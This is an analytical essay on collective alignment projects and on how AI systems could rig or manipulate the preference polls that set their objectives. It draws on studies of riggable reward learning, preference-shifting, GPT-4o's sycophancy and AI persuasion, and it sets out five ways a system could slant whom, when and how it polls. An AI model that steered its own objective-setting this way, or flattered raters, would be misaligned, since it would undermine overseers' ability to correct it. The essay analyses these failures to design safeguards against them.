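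This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement that was equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement to pass, since 0.85 × 0.85 is 0.723. There were too few votes per statement to support such a precise cut-off. Even if all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have averaged 139, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points before dividing the voters into groups. Chance therefore partly decided which statements near the cut-off passed.

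Next, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They used this format because Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, has a model compare two replies and pick the one that better fits a principle. The model's choices replace human ratings. Rewording can change a statement's meaning. Someone who writes that an AI should never do something is setting a limit, but the model only picks the reply that does less of it, even if both replies cross that limit.

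The researchers trained two models the same way, except that one used the public's principles and the other used Anthropic's. They had people chat with both at once and choose the better reply, then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Measure | Public principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
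| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The paper's summary calls the two models equivalent on these measures. That is fair for the first three, but the model using Anthropic's principles scored higher on harmlessness by a barely statistically significant margin. The difference was still small, as a 22-point Elo advantage means winning about 53% of comparisons.

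BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased than the one trained on Anthropic's document in all nine categories, and the improvement for disability was comparatively large. The public had asked for responses that were accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's document did not specifically address.

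About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public emphasized objectivity more, and this seems to have affected the model's behavior. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the publicly trained model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the model resembled the public less because it was impartial, as the public had asked.

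The experiment shows that a developer can train on public principles with little or no loss of ability. It is weaker evidence that the model did what participants wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed the principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is often where people disagree most. The experiment used models from the Claude Instant 1.2 generation, which are long out of date. 1,002 Americans shaped a test model in 2023, but this is no evidence that the public had a part in the constitution Anthropic published in 2026.

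### OpenAI's comparison of people with its rules

OpenAI began with its *Model Spec* (2025), which contains platform-level rules and defaults that users or developers can override, and looked for places where the public disagreed with it. For the exercise it reported in August 2025, OpenAI wrote prompts about parts of the document that seemed open to disagreement, such as when to express uncertainty or how to handle political views. It asked the participants whose criteria later went into CoVal to rank four replies to each prompt, but did not ask them to read the document. A model had written three of the replies to represent different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth.

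HyperAI's catalog entry for the *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset* lists 18,384 evaluations of 1,078 prompts by 1,012 people. That is about 17 people per prompt, too few to settle any single case. If they split evenly between two replies, the margin of error would be about 24 points, even for a random sample. So any conclusions had to come from patterns across many prompts.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec's rules, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, use those rules to rank the same replies. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

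The 80% figure measures how often people agreed with one model's interpretation of the rules, not how many people approve of the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably affected its interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from that earlier training. Researchers could check this by having the same model rank the replies without the Model Spec and measuring how far agreement falls. The selection of replies also matters, because people could reveal a disagreement with the rules only if one of the four replies expressed it.

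OpenAI then had a reasoning model and a researcher each draft amendments. The automated procedure kept the proposals that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the crowd's. One version read conversations in large batches and another read them one at a time, and they produced many of the same proposals. For the researcher's amendments, a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address each one.

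The researcher noticed things that the automated procedure missed. From one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that people would want the assistant to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. But one person cannot read everything if a company polls a million users, while the automated procedure can. However, the procedure selects amendments by how well they reproduce a particular set of rankings, so it may favor wording that suits the prompts behind those rankings and works badly on others.

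Staff then reviewed the proposals, taking into account safety policy, product changes already under way and risks participants had not considered. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially those at the platform level. The public therefore had the most influence over defaults, many of which users can already change themselves, and the least over rules users can't change.

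OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, gives the clearest account of the outcome. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same decisions but relies on the same OpenAI post, so it does not independently confirm them.

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the rule on persuasive political content | Adopted | The new text allows content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic and whichever politician or party it concerns, if it does not exploit the traits of a person or group |
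| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale, individualized political targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended to allow it but wanted more research and product work first |

The adopted change makes an existing permission more explicit, whereas the proposal staff rejected would have loosened a restriction. Many participants favored tailored political content, but each was judging single replies, and a single persuasive message looks harmless. The danger comes from sending millions of messages, each adapted to its reader. Staff had a good reason to overrule the participants, because the survey didn't cover that danger. OpenAI's help page *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits individualized or segmented campaign messages even when a person reviews them before sending.

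OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals. It says finding out whether an amendment reflected their wishes would require asking them about the amendment and its effects on the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

In the CoVal follow-up, published in January 2026, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked new replies but were not asked to judge the amendments. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unclear or irrelevant criteria from those that people had written, which left about 15,000. They then made a shorter version that kept at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

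The shorter version leaves out significant parts of what participants wanted. For the manager who wanted to avoid hiring women, participants had supported both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that doesn't scold. Neither is among the final four criteria, which are to warn about legal penalties, challenge sexist stereotypes, point out the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage job advertisements aimed only at men. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the shorter version also omits a request to include the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues say that the short version often reflects the dominant views in their sample. They also released the full list, so readers can see what was left out.

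### Dialogues that end with a vote

Konya and colleagues designed a process in which the public sees the final text. As part of an OpenAI program on democratic input, they ran it three times with US participants to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000.

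A run begins with an online dialogue among 200 to 300 people. They read about the issue, write answers to open questions and vote on one another's answers. Because there are hundreds of answers, each person votes on a small fraction of them, and a machine-learning model predicts their other votes. The researchers then use max-min, which scores each answer by its support in the demographic group that favors it least, to find the answers with the highest scores. Many of the votes behind those scores are therefore predictions, and a group with few members in the dialogue can determine the result.

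GPT-4 summarizes the most widely supported answers and drafts 30 to 40 policy clauses. It also estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly a participant's answer supports each clause. Multiplying this estimate by the answer's max-min agreement gives the clause a justification score. In one example, an answer with 0.6 agreement supported a clause at 0.8, so the score was 0.48. The facilitators review the ranked list and choose 7 to 15 clauses.

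Experts then revise the draft. A clause on medical advice required the assistant to use "trusted sources" but didn't define them. After hearing from doctors, the facilitators added a ranking of sources, with medical societies' guidelines first and individual doctors' opinions last. This is a sensible use of expertise, because most people who want reliable medical information have no view on how to rank types of evidence. However, the facilitators found the experts through their personal networks, and other experts might have made different changes.

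In a second dialogue, members of the public comment on the revised draft and give reasons for and against it. The facilitators revise it again and collect the most widely shared reasons on both sides. About 1,000 people read the final text and those reasons, then vote on the text. Support for the guidelines was 75% on medical advice, 78% on vaccines and 81% on wars and conflicts. It was at least 70% in every demographic group the researchers examined. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%.

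Voting is better than guessing whether the draft reflects what people meant, but participants could only vote yes or no on a single text. Someone who supports the guidelines might still prefer the company's existing policy or a stricter version, and the vote offered neither option. The level of support also depended on when the researchers asked about it. They asked participants whether they supported a policy, had them evaluate its clauses one by one, and then asked again. Support rose every time. Konya and colleagues see this as basic evidence that deliberation changed people's minds. Another possible explanation is that people who have just approved most of the clauses feel they should approve the whole.

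The process also works best on questions where people can find common ground. If users are deeply divided over drug warnings, every clear policy may score badly with one group, and only vague clauses such as "be helpful about medicines" will pass. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process doesn't directly handle cases where there is no consensus but someone still has to decide, and they suggest counting approvals instead. For drug warnings, letting each user choose their own setting would often be better still.

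### Building rules from people's reasons

A developer who already has thousands of human judgments may want to extract rules from them without running another poll. An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, has a language model guess which principles would explain people's choices between replies. But several principles can explain the same choice. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) describe a user who writes a sentence with two made-up words. Both replies politely ask what the user means, and a rater prefers the longer one. A model might infer that people like detail, but the rater wrote that the shorter reply was a little snarky and dismissive.

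The Grounded Constitutional AI method derives principles from people's stated reasons. Some come from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters explained their choices between replies. Others come from PRISM, a survey in which people described in their own words how an AI should behave. A language model rewrites each statement as one or more general principles. Software groups similar principles, and the model summarizes the most typical ones in each group.

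Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 explanations and 11.5% of the PRISM answers, while words related to safety appeared in 2.5% and 10.7%. People comparing two ordinary replies have little reason to mention dangers that neither reply presents, so a developer that learned its rules only from everyday comparisons could wrongly conclude that users hardly care about safety.

The method then scores the principles. For those from HelpSteer2, the score is

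correct predictions of raters' choices/(relevant cases + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator penalizes principles that rarely apply. A principle that applies to 10 cases and predicts all of them correctly scores 10/19, or 0.53. One that applies to 500 cases and predicts 350 correctly scores 350/509, or 0.69. This is reasonable protection against lucky guesses, but it also lowers the scores of principles for rare and serious situations, such as a dangerous drug interaction.

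PRISM answers don't refer to particular replies, so the researchers scored the principles drawn from them by how similar the statements in each group were. They call this a "soft proxy for consensus", but it is a poor one, because similar wording does not show that anyone outside the group agrees. The researchers chose to give each source half the places in the final constitution, taking the top five principles from each. This ensured that broader values appeared alongside advice about clear and complete replies.

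Bell and colleagues showed 51 people the resulting constitution and one produced by the older method. Forty-one personally preferred the new constitution and 10 preferred the old one. But the older method used only the HelpSteer2 data, while the new constitution also contained principles from PRISM, and participants who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness always preferred the new one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the written reasons made the difference. A fairer test would give both methods the same data, with and without those reasons.

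Another 50 people rated principles from the two documents one at a time, and they barely preferred one document's principles to the other's. This suggests a problem with any poll that asks about rules separately, as the Polis exercise did. People may approve of every rule on a list and still dislike the list because of what it leaves out, which a developer can only discover by showing them the whole document.

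The researchers also trained two versions of a small model, Mistral-7B, on the competing constitutions. The two versions scored almost the same on knowledge and social bias, whereas the public's principles reduced bias in Anthropic's experiment. Public input evidently doesn't always reduce bias, and its effect may depend on which principles people supply and how the developer trains on them. However, on 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of replies from the model with the new constitution and 37% of replies from the other. Bell and colleagues say that their method produces only candidate constitutions, which developers should check with the people concerned before use.

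### Decisions that no respondent saw

In all four projects, staff or models made important decisions out of the respondents' sight:

| Project | What respondents judged | Decisions they did not see | Vote on the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Collective Constitutional AI* | Single statements | Which statements to remove, where to set the cut-off, how to merge and reword the rest | No |
| OpenAI | Four replies to each prompt | How a model read the rules, which amendments to draft, which ones to adopt | No |
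| Konya and colleagues | Other people's answers, then a draft, then the final text | Which votes a model predicted, which clauses to drop, which experts to consult | Yes, by about 1,000 people |
| Bell and colleagues | Pairs of replies, or an open question about values | How models rewrote and grouped the reasons, how to score them, how many principles to take from each source | No, though 51 other people compared it with a rival text |

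Some of these decisions are easy to check afterward. The researchers behind the Polis exercise published the votes and the code they used to build the constitution, so anyone can apply majority rule or a different cut-off and see which principles change. OpenAI released its participants' rankings, and Konya and colleagues released their data and code. The developer's choice of rule matters little for a principle that survives under every reasonable rule, but if a principle appears under only one, the developer should explain why it chose that rule.

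Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's internal review in this way, because the staff weighed safety policies and product plans that are not in the data. For decisions like these, a developer can publish every proposal, including the ones it rejects, with the level of public support, the decision and the reason for it.

Wording is easier to test, because the developer can ask the respondents. It could show them the sentence "mention dangerous drug interactions once per conversation" and a few replies from a model following it, then ask whether this is what they had in mind. Some who voted for warnings might not have wanted one about grapefruit's drug interactions every time they plan breakfast. Finding the same people again is practical, since the CoVal follow-up brought back about two-thirds of the original participants.

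## How the system that asks can steer the answers

Checking a rule's wording with the people who answered the poll only helps if whoever runs the poll wants a true answer. An AI system that helps run the poll may benefit from some answers more than others. Suppose the system is an assistant whose developer scores it on how well it follows whatever rule users choose. It would get nearly full marks on "Never bring up medicines", which is easy to follow. "Catch every dangerous combination" is hard, because the assistant has to recognize brand names, keep track of what the user takes and know some pharmacology. The assistant would therefore score higher if the poll favored silence.

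This doesn't require the system to scheme. Training strengthens whatever behavior raised the score, so if the system has some control over the polling, training will favor ways of polling that tend to produce easy rules. It could do this in at least five ways without falsifying a single answer:

- It can choose whom to ask, for example users who take no medicine.
- It can choose when to ask, such as the week after a news story about needless health scares.
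- It can choose the words. "Should the assistant interrupt you with medical warnings?" will probably get less support than "Should the assistant tell you about a danger?"
- It can choose what people experience beforehand. A month of clumsy warnings about every grapefruit recipe would turn many users against warnings in general.
- It can avoid asking at all, if the current rule is easier than the one a poll would probably produce.

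Human pollsters also slant questions by accident, but not necessarily all in the same direction. A system trained on the poll results would slant its questions toward preferences that are easy for it to satisfy.

A system has an incentive to steer a poll only if it can affect the poll and the outcome affects its score. Developers usually collect preferences in one stage and train on them in another, with staff in between, which weakens the link between the poll and the score. But a company that writes the questions has a similar incentive, because it also has to build what people ask for, and some requests are cheaper to build than others.

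### A child with two careers

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) analyzes agents that learn their objective while pursuing it. Its running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. The child would score 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor, because success comes more easily in banking. Whether the child can steer the answer by choosing which parent to ask depends on what it expects each parent to say.

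| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

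A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the right objective, and the system can discover those facts but not change them. Let μ be a possible world, R an objective, and h the full history of what the system has done and observed. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule η linking worlds to objectives such that

P(R | h) = sum over all worlds μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h)

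The system's actions appear only in h, so they can change what the system believes about the world but not which objective goes with which world. When the parents agree, asking either one only tells the child which world it lives in.

A process is unriggable if the system can't shift, on average, what it will learn. Let e(h) be the average of the possible objectives after history h, weighted by their probabilities, and let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The process is unriggable if, from any point onward,

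sum over all histories h of P(h | π) × e(h)

comes out the same for every policy π. If some policy changes it, the process is riggable. For the child who knows what each parent will say, the sum is "banker" under the policy of asking the mother and "doctor" under the policy of asking the father. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, this child is choosing a career, not learning which one is right.

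Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose a child will pursue whichever career the parent it asks recommends. If each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, the child can't improve its odds of hearing "banker" by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents would give different answers, its career still depends on that choice, and not only on facts about the world. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible worlds is rich enough, any unriggable process has the same expected objective as some uninfluenceable one.

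An unriggable process can still be manipulated, as their chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent's objective is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the objective, so that it must make the other side win. The odds of each objective stay at one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its objective every time. A polling system that swapped the "yes" and "no" boxes before an evenly balanced poll would leave the odds unchanged and get every result backward.

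A riggable process can even lead a system to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career it ends up in. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 beats the 1 it would get as a doctor. Asking the father would have scored one point higher by either the banker's standard or the doctor's, but the child gives up that point to get the easier objective. Rescaling the scores so that both careers are worth the same would remove the incentive here, but the process would still be riggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabeling of its objectives would make the highest-scoring policy accept a guaranteed loss of this kind.

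An AI system might have to poll one of two regions about drug warnings and adopt the rule that the majority there prefers. Earlier surveys show that people on the coast want the assistant to keep quiet about medicines, while people inland want it to catch dangerous combinations. The system would score 10 under the coastal rule and 1 under the inland rule, so it polls the coast. Even if it samples randomly there, words the question fairly, reports the right margin of error and gets sincere answers, the result is biased. All of the bias comes from the choice of region, which an outsider could easily mistake for a budget decision. The choice would do no harm if the two regions always agreed.

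### What the simulated agents did

Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents by trial and error on a grid of 12 squares. The first parent an agent reaches decides whether it will be a banker or a doctor, and until then it treats the two careers as equally likely. The father is one square west of the starting point and the mother is two squares east. Money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south. A banker gets 10 points for the money, a doctor gets 1 point for the stethoscope, and the agent loses 0.1 points for every move. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared each agent with another that pursued whatever career the mother would name.

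| What the parents would say | What the agent did | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Score of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, all equally likely | Asked the father and did as he said | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

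The agent could already predict that the mother would say "banker", but it walked over to ask her anyway because only an actual answer could make it certain of its objective. The detour lowered its score by 0.4 points and gave it no new information. Similarly, a system that commissions a poll whose result it can already predict wastes money and makes its choice look better supported than it is.

When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. With no answer on record, it could count the money at half its value, for a score of 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9, whereas asking would have scored less than 1. By the answer the mother would have given, the money was worth nothing and the agent had only incurred the 0.1 penalty for moving. In real polling, outsiders may find this failure the hardest to notice, because a poll that never took place leaves no data.

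The agent facing four equally likely combinations asked the father because he was closer. It calculated that it would average (9.7 + 0.7)/2 = 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then scores −0.3 by the mother's answer, so its true average is (5.2 − 0.3)/2 = 2.45. A developer that surveys its account holders because it already has their email addresses makes a similar choice.

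When the parents always agreed, the two kinds of agent behaved identically and both scored 5.2. The grid is far simpler than any real poll, but it shows that all three failures can follow from how the designer scores the agent.

### Acting on the answer people would have given

Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the objective to an answer that the system can't affect, and they illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to pursue the objective that someone put in an envelope an hour ago can't change that objective. If someone is going to write the objective an hour from now, the agent can write its own first. If the agent is told instead to pursue what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what the person would have written.

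A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by picking a default policy, such as "ask the mother", and setting the objective to whatever that policy would have produced. For a poll, the default could be to put one fixed question to 1,000 randomly chosen adults on March 1. The system would then have to pursue what those adults would have said if it had done nothing to affect them, so it would gain nothing by polling only the coast or by annoying people with clumsy warnings in February.

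A developer could use a control group to estimate what people would have said without the system's influence. Suppose it withholds new warnings from 500 randomly chosen users for two months, then polls them along with 500 users who received the warnings. If 50% of the people without warnings want them, compared with 62% of the people who had them, then the experience raised support by about 12 points, give or take 6. This gets harder as a system spreads, because people in the control group talk to users, read text that the system wrote and work in offices that depend on it. Once nearly everyone has used a system for years, hardly anyone is left to form a control group.

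The remedy also has a drawback. In the example, the system would act on the 50%, even though the 62% have tried the warnings and may know better. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking". But a question fixed in March can't cover a danger that people first notice in June, and the earlier case for open questions and repeated polls was that they keep a system correctable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to change. For polls, one compromise would be to let people revise the questions and repeat the poll as often as they like, while giving the system no part in deciding when or how.

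### When asking changes what people want

The counterfactual remedy treats every change that a system causes in people as contamination. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, look at what a system should do if people's wants change because of it. In the usual model of training, one fixed reward function scores every action. Here the reward function R_θ depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can change that state. The model describes this with

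T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in state θ, leads to a new state of the world s′ and a new state of the person θ′. The same action can therefore score well with one version of a person and badly with another.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. He rates the two actions as follows:

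| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he started | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, each based on his preferences at the time. Doing nothing earns 10 at every step. Showing him the content earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each one after that. Doing nothing is ahead by 20 to 0 after two steps, but showing him the content is ahead by 100 to 30 after three, and the gap keeps growing. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore change Bob's preferences by showing him the content, and anyone who polls him afterward will find that he sincerely approves.

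Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead, and find a weakness in every one.

| Objective | What the system tries to satisfy | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's judgment at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's judgment at the end | Converts Bob even if it plans only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's judgment at the start | Leaves Bob alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
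| Natural shifts | The judgments the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still push them into things they come to hate |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's judgment at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how she changes | Often allows nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's judgment of the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and still rewards clickbait |
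| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the authority | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Only what every version of the person finds at least as good as having no system | Often allows nothing but inaction |

Neither a longer nor a shorter planning horizon reliably solves the problem. A system that considers only the next step can't plan slow manipulation, but it will serve clickbait, which people enjoy at first and then learn to distrust. A system that plans further ahead can account for that distrust, but converting Bob also becomes worthwhile. Following a person's original wishes can go wrong too. Another character, Derek, dreams of becoming a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

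A developer faces the same choice when setting the date of a poll. It can rely on people's initial judgment by asking them about drug warnings before release, or on something close to their final judgment by asking after they have lived with the warnings for a year, when the warnings have helped to form that judgment. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on people's ratings of finished replies resembles the final-reward objective, and training recommender systems on engagement resembles the real-time one.

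These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. The researchers chose the ratings themselves. They also assumed that the designer knows every version of each person's wants and how the system would change them. No poll could establish this, so the real problem is harder than the one they modeled.

### Which influence is acceptable

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates the nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once she is up and energized. Many people who would object to the system that converts Bob would probably approve of the trainer. No formula based only on the ratings can treat the two cases differently, so someone has to judge what kind of change each system is causing.

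Carroll and colleagues define influence as making a person's wants develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. But it isn't always clear what doing nothing would mean. A social media feed has to put something at the top, and any order will affect its readers. Their definition also counts plain information as influence, and deliberative polls influence people this way on purpose. If the assistant tells the marmalade maker how often grapefruit harms people on her drug, and she then decides that she wants warnings, it has influenced her.

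One reasonable test of influence is whether people would accept it both before and after it happens. Most people would agree to hear the facts about grapefruit, and few would later wish they hadn't. Bob would refuse beforehand. Diana would also refuse while tired, which suggests that people should be able to consent at a calmer moment, such as when she signs up for the trainer. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly represent wishes about being influenced, but a poll can be used to collect them by including the question "May the assistant try to change your mind about this?"

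Accurate information can still be slanted. An assistant that describes only the people who went to hospital will produce more support for warnings than one that also says how rare such cases are. One test for slant is whether the system would have mentioned the same facts if they had moved opinion the other way. Outsiders can't see how the system chooses its facts, but they can have supporters and opponents of the warnings each choose some of the facts instead.

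### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

User ratings were part of the cause. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that it focused too much on short-term feedback for this update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the later post as saying that the update had introduced an extra reward signal based on those ratings and that the changes weakened the primary signal.

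A thumbs-up button is a one-question poll about the reply above it. The model writes that reply, so it determines what the respondent reads just before she answers. Training reinforces whatever earns approval, which often includes flattery.

OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because of favorable results from A/B tests, which compare how users respond to different versions. Those tests were a weak check on the ratings because they also relied on users' reactions to the model. The testers' warnings proved right, as did complaints from users after the release.

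This case shows that a training process can distort the answers it depends on without anyone intending it to. It was not rigging in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because OpenAI's staff chose to use the ratings and decided how much weight to give them, and the model did not determine whom to ask or what to learn.

OpenAI responded by planning to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this would help with flattery that users eventually tire of, as it does with clickbait. It would help less with influence that people come to endorse, since Bob remains highly satisfied in the long term.

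### How far AI can change opinions

Several experiments have measured how well AI systems persuade people when told to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews two from 2025. In one, in the United States, Canada and Poland, AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The other found that replies persuaded people mainly because they were rich in facts, and that tailoring them to the individual had only small effects. A 2024 study, however, found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

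*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with people who had good reason to be persuasive. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers measured the change against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. After extensive coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points.

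Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and it did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

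In a separate test, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, about as long as the Anthropic Interviewer's. A 13-point shift is roughly four times the margin of error of a random sample of 1,000, so an interviewer that argued for one side could easily reverse a close result. But Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, whereas an AI interviewer is told to ask questions, so their experiments don't show how much an ordinary interview changes people's minds. They still suggest precautions, such as recording the main answer before the conversation starts and keeping the interviewer from making factual claims. Keeping the interviewer's messages short would not be enough on its own, because even the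 restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters were on average.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A developer that polled people right after such a conversation and changed its rules accordingly would be acting on opinions that most of them no longer held by the following year. The developer could detect this by repeating the poll some months later, before making the change permanent.

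Bob's conversion is plausible too. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories and another in which it persuaded people to stop believing them.

These experiments are evidence that models can influence answers, but none tested whether a system would steer a poll about its own objective. Humans chose the positions that the models argued for, and the models had nothing to gain from the outcome. To test this, researchers would need to give a system some control over a poll, make its score depend on the result, and compare its choices with those it makes when its score doesn't.

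### Push polls and commissioned questions

Political campaigns have long used fake polls to change opinions. In a push poll, a caller pretends to conduct a survey to spread damaging claims about a candidate. Insights Association's *Push polls* describes calls of 30 to 60 seconds that put a few leading questions to many thousands of people, while genuine research calls take at least several minutes and go to a small representative sample. According to Ballotpedia's *Push polling*, nobody collects or analyzes the answers to a push poll. The ethics committee of the American Association of Political Consultants unanimously condemned the practice in December 1995. AAPOR (2017) also condemned it when criticizing a web survey by the Trump/Pence campaign that ended with a request for donations.

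An AI system could steer a poll about its own rules without showing any of these signs. It could write a long, carefully worded poll, name the sponsor truthfully, survey a representative sample of the coast and analyze every answer. The system needs the data because the result changes its objective.

Polls that a party commissions for its own use are a closer comparison. Ballotpedia notes that parties may legitimately include negative information in a survey to test whether a message works. For example, a campaign might ask people how they intend to vote, read them three criticisms of the opponent, and ask again. Comparing the two answers shows how the criticisms changed people's opinions. The campaign misleads people only if it publishes the second result as the state of public opinion. An AI developer could mislead people in the same way by describing drug interactions in detail and then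 reporting only how many people want warnings after hearing the description.

AAPOR (2007) advises people who suspect that a survey is really telemarketing to find out who is conducting it, how many people it will reach, what it asks and how the organization will use the information. For an AI poll, how the answers will be used matters most, because respondents may not realize that their answers could change how the system treats other people.

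### Taking the asking away from the system

Developers could adopt three safeguards, each of which blocks only some of the ways a system can steer its own polls. They could publish fixed questions in advance, have an independent body choose the sample and ask the questions, and give random halves of the sample different wordings.

| How the system could steer | Fixed questions | Independent body | Split wordings |
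|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to ask | No help | Prevents it | No help |
| Choosing when to ask | No help unless the date is fixed too | Prevents it | No help |
| Choosing the words | Prevents late changes, but not a slanted original | Prevents it if the body writes the questions | Can reveal it |
| Shaping people's experience beforehand | No help, and may make it easier | Helps only with a control group | No help |
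| Not asking at all | No help without a schedule | Prevents it if the body sets the schedule | No help |

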